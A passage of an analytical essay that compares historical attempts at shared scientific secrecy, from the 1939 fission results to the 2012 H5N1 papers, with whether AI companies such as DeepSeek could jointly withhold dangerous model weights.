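There is also some evidence that DeepSeek's concern is real. *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (South China Morning Post, September 2025) reported that the company had already tested its models for such risks internally. DeepSeek had not announced those tests, so it was not running them for publicity, although the government was promoting safety at the time. In October 2026, CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which gave the company a more immediate reason to worry.

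A company can have all of these motives at once, but they lead to different behaviour when conditions change. A company worried about misuse would have reason to withhold a dangerous model even if Beijing licensed it automatically and publishing it would win customers. DeepSeek has not yet said that it has withheld a particular model under the policy. Inc. Russia expects that if it does withhold one, companies that need to run models on their own hardware will turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. Those rivals would then have to choose between withholding their own models and taking DeepSeek's users.

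## What happened when scientists tried to keep results secret together

In 1939 a few physicists wanted to keep a dangerous result private, but only if everyone else who could publish it did the same. Scientists have since made several other attempts to keep results secret together, some of which lasted much longer than others. DeepSeek's rivals now face a similar choice about whether to release model weights.

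### Fission in 1939

News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had feared since 1933 that a chain reaction might make enormous bombs possible. Uranium could sustain one only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons, the particles that split further atoms. Szilard wanted to keep secret whether it did. He couldn't hide the possibility of a bomb, which was already common knowledge, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery.

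*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. When Szilard raised the idea of secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, that he might later send a cable about withholding results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French reported that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

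The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to science, but he agreed to accept a majority decision, an approach similar to the later principle of conformity. The group asked the journal to hold the papers.

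Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each atom released, so there was still a result to keep secret. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Leading British physicists and a rival team in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the plan would work but went along.

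The French replied that the plan was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington team's work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless and that the team had since promised to cooperate. Joliot cabled back that he would publish. His group's estimate of the number of neutrons appeared on 22 April, and the Columbia group released its papers too.

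Joliot explained his reasons to Szilard in a letter of 19 April. He agreed with the principle of a pact but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He added that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy was at stake. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account from 1945, gives a slightly different reason, a letter in *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

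Weart describes other motives that Joliot left out of his letter. As far as the French knew, only two refugees were behind the plan, and the French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to it. They also worried that they would struggle to raise money for their nuclear power research if others published first.

Szilard thought the Americans should keep their results secret even if Joliot's team in France published. He reasoned that Joliot would eventually have to join them in secrecy, because they could read his results while he couldn't read theirs. A closed AI developer has the same advantage, since it can download and study a rival's open model without revealing its own. Fermi was unconvinced because he thought there was nothing left to keep secret.

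Weart thinks the pact came "within an inch of success" and that its failure was disastrous. The April paper led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. The pact would have needed to last only about five months, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway when war began in September. But it left out German and Soviet laboratories, which could have done the experiment themselves in that time. It would probably have delayed them by months at most, though those were the months just before the war.

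### The secrecy that held from 1940

American physicists kept publishing after war broke out in Europe. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors in February 1940, and suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up the credit for a publication. In April a US admiral told the scientists that they could censor themselves however they wanted, but that the government would do nothing.

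That spring Fermi measured how well carbon would work in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he kept it private after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, made the same request. Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper that pointed towards a new element, later named plutonium.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of the process that Turner had described, without having seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the publication made American physicists more willing to accept censorship. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April and Weart dates it to about June, but both describe a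 voluntary system that soon stopped publication. The system was still nominally running in June 1945.

Scientists who withheld papers could still get credit for being first. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) describes three papers that Berkeley scientists submitted in early 1941 and *Physical Review* printed in April 1946, with a footnote explaining that the authors had voluntarily withheld them until the end of the war. Newspapers cooperated too. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in *Physics Today*, reports that from 1943 the wartime Office of Censorship asked them to avoid details about atomic energy, although it had no legal power over them.

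The war explains much of the difference from 1939. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier. The system also required less cooperation, because it covered one country's journals and did not need the agreement of a rival in Paris.

The secrecy could also survive a breach because the secret had several parts. Weart lists nine discoveries that led to the atomic bomb. Scientists had published five of them by March 1939 and withheld the other four. McMillan and Abelson revealed part of one of the four. Joliot's paper of April 1939, by contrast, had given away nearly everything Szilard was then trying to protect.

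Withholding the carbon result may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the correct figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians are less sure, because German army researchers had evidence that impurities explained the bad result but still considered pure carbon too expensive. The United States mainly used the years of secrecy to build the bomb.

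### How the silence alerted a Soviet physicist

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. While serving in the army, he noticed that foreign articles on uranium had stopped appearing, and concluded that other countries had classified the work and were building a bomb. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he wrote to several scientists and officials in 1941 and 1942, including Stalin and Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project. The Nuclear Museum dates his letters to Kurchatov and Stalin to 1942.

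The silence was easy to notice. In the same period, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov, who later said that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed.

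Flerov's letters were only part of the reason for the Soviet programme. According to the Wilson Center, Stalin started a small one in late 1942 or early 1943 after pressure from his own scientists and intelligence reports about the British and American project. The missing articles revealed that a project existed, and spies supplied better evidence. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

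AI companies usually announce a model even when they withhold its weights, so outsiders can infer less from their silence. But the announcement can prompt others to try to copy the model, as happened with GPT-2.

### The hydrogen-bomb article of 1979

The countries that built hydrogen bombs all had reasons to keep the design from others. In early 1979, about 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had the bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, then pieced together an explanation of the design for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Bostrom and colleagues say the magazine's staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite and fuelled the Cold War. The staff thought the article was worth publishing even though it might help some countries get the bomb.

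In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) barred *The Progressive* from printing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. He did not think the article would let amateurs make a weapon, writing that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner by saving it time on ideas that don't work, and that delaying such a country could be valuable. He also reasoned that a court could later correct a wrongful ban on publication, but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

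The order applied to only one magazine. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote a letter to a senator explaining the same ideas, and copies reached several newspapers. On Saturday 15 September the government got an order against one of them, the *Daily Californian*. The next day another, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter, and on Monday the government dropped its suit. Its officials considered Hansen's version more accurate than Morland's, according to UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979).

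The lawsuit may also have contributed to the secret getting out. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, officials thought someone had leaked material from the government's sealed court filings. A lawyer for *The Progressive* denied that his clients had given Morland's research to Hansen.

The injunction delayed publication by about six months, and the government could not have prepared any defence in that time. A later letter to a newspaper editor, *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?*, argues that there is no evidence that anyone built a bomb because of the magazine's article. That is weak reassurance, since a country that used the article would have no reason to admit it. A better reason to think the harm was limited is that building a bomb also takes factories, materials and experts.

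### Public-key cryptography in the 1970s

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's communications-intelligence agency, worked out the idea and two practical methods between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same idea, which they had reached independently, in "New Directions in Cryptography". Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had come up with a similar scheme in 1974. GCHQ had kept the idea from the public for about six years, and for the next 21 it hid only the fact that its staff had thought of it first.

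The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, had no such power over university researchers. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society for engineers that papers on cryptography at an upcoming conference might break export rules. Hellman went anyway, and on the advice of Stanford's lawyer he presented his students' papers himself. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but lifted the order after protests.

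The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to negotiation. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA before publishing but be free to ignore its comments. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by Merkle at the NSA's request, but a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The NSA feared losing its ability to read foreign messages, while the academics thought the public needed strong codes. Better evidence about the danger would not have settled that disagreement. Most of the academics never agreed to secrecy, so publishing did not break an agreement.

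### The recombinant-DNA pause of 1974–75

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until somebody had judged the risks. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments.

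No one is known to have broken the pause, even though the techniques were spreading quickly and many laboratories could have used them. The letter asked for a pause of only a few months and left scientists plenty of other work. Many of them also depended on public funding, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar precautions into rules for the laboratories it funded.

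Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke those rules in 1977 by using genetic material that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the results and started again with approved material. Other laboratories' caution still reduced the risk, because each laboratory created only the risk of its own experiments. If 30 laboratories each posed the same risk and one ignored the pause, the pause would still remove 29/30 of the total risk.

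Judge Warren's ruling in the *Progressive* case mentions a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that recombinant DNA might one day produce a means of destruction that nobody should publish. The Asilomar pause covered experiments and left scientists free to publish what they already knew, so it did not test how they would handle such a discovery.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011–12

Biologists faced the question of whether to keep results secret in 2011, when two teams independently made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. Both teams had NIH funding.

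Bostrom and colleagues note that a group of journals had agreed in the early 2000s to screen such papers for misuse, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that the journals publish the papers' conclusions but leave out the methods. Officials would give the full details only to people who needed them.

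In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which ended up lasting a year. The following month, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly set up a system for deciding who should see the details. In March the advisory board considered revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

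The Dutch government then told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal was an export that needed a licence. He first said he would not apply, then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the government had been right to require the licence. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the licence was required.

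The Dutch government could have refused the licence but granted it. If it had refused, Fouchier would have risked prosecution by publishing, but this would not have stopped Kawaoka from publishing. Both researchers waited while officials decided, and US agencies used the time to write stricter rules for funding such work. But Fouchier had already described his main findings at a conference in September 2011, so only the methods were still secret.

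### What the longer delays had in common

The table compares the cases. The first column after the name counts those who could have revealed the result or done the experiment.

| Case | Capable parties | Shared employer or state | Control of publication | Independent rediscovery | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron results, 1939 | Two teams, with others close behind | No | American and British journals were willing, but France was outside | Almost at once | About three weeks |
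| Fission results, 1940–46 | American laboratories | One state | Editors and a committee | Partly, abroad | Up to five years |
| Hydrogen-bomb design | Five governments, then skilled amateurs | Each government employed its own experts | Secrecy laws, then an injunction | Yes | About 26 years, then six months |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, then American academics | Only within GCHQ | GCHQ controlled its staff, and the NSA could only ask | Yes, several times | About six years |
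| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories | Many shared a public funder | None, as the pause covered experiments | Easy for many laboratories | Seven months, then rules |
| H5N1 methods | Two teams | A shared funder, but two states | Two journals and a Dutch licence | Two similar results | Four to six months after the board objected |

The number of groups able to break ranks does not explain much about whether restraint lasted. Two teams failed to keep the neutron results secret for a month, while many laboratories kept to the recombinant-DNA pause. The arrangements that lasted longer involved an employer, a funder or a group of editors whom the scientists could not easily ignore. Physicists in 1940 and biologists in 1974 also expected the restrictions to end, so they were not giving up the work for good.

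The length of a delay is also a poor guide to its value. The seven-month pause before Asilomar led to safety rules that laboratories used for years. GCHQ had a six-year lead on public-key cryptography but, as far as the published history shows, made little practical use of it before academics caught up.

Shared secrecy has survived a defector only when the defector published part of the secret. In 1940, American physicists kept their other results private after McMillan and Abelson published one. Nobody restored secrecy after someone had published the whole secret, as Hansen did in his letter and Diffie and Hellman did in their paper.

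### How model weights compare

Building a strong AI model costs much more than rediscovering most of these secrets did. Hansen worked out the hydrogen-bomb design as a private citizen, and Merkle was a student. Training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An amateur cannot do that, so a pact on weights needs to cover fewer parties than a pact on an idea would.

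The same training expense makes a breach worse, because anyone who downloads a model gets the result of that training, while Hansen's readers would still have needed a state's industry to make a bomb. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 for a day on two eight-chip servers takes 384 chip-hours, about one seventy-thousandth of the amount used in training.

Publishing a model's weights also releases all of its abilities at once. Physicists in 1940 could keep three results secret after a fourth got out, but a developer that publishes its best model has nothing left to withhold at that level. The closest equivalent is to publish a model that was trained without certain dangerous knowledge, as Chinese developers have begun to do with hacking.

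An AI company can give a vetted researcher hosted access to a model and withdraw it later, an option the flu researchers lacked. Anyone who saw the H5N1 methods could copy them, so officials had to decide whom to trust with them permanently. Withholding weights therefore hinders science less than withholding the H5N1 methods did in 2012.

The physicists' incentives are harder to copy. A dated footnote satisfied the Berkeley physicists because they wanted credit for being first. Moonshot AI and Amazon publish to win users, and by the time they could publish a withheld model, customers would have switched to a better one. No single employer or funder has authority over both companies, and their governments compete with each other.

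A leak like that of Meta's LLaMA weights could also break a pact among companies, so the pact depends on every person who can copy the file. Suppose seven companies each give 200 employees access to the weights of a dangerous model, and each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks them that year is 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 25 per cent. If each company limited access to 20 people, the chance would be about 87 per cent.
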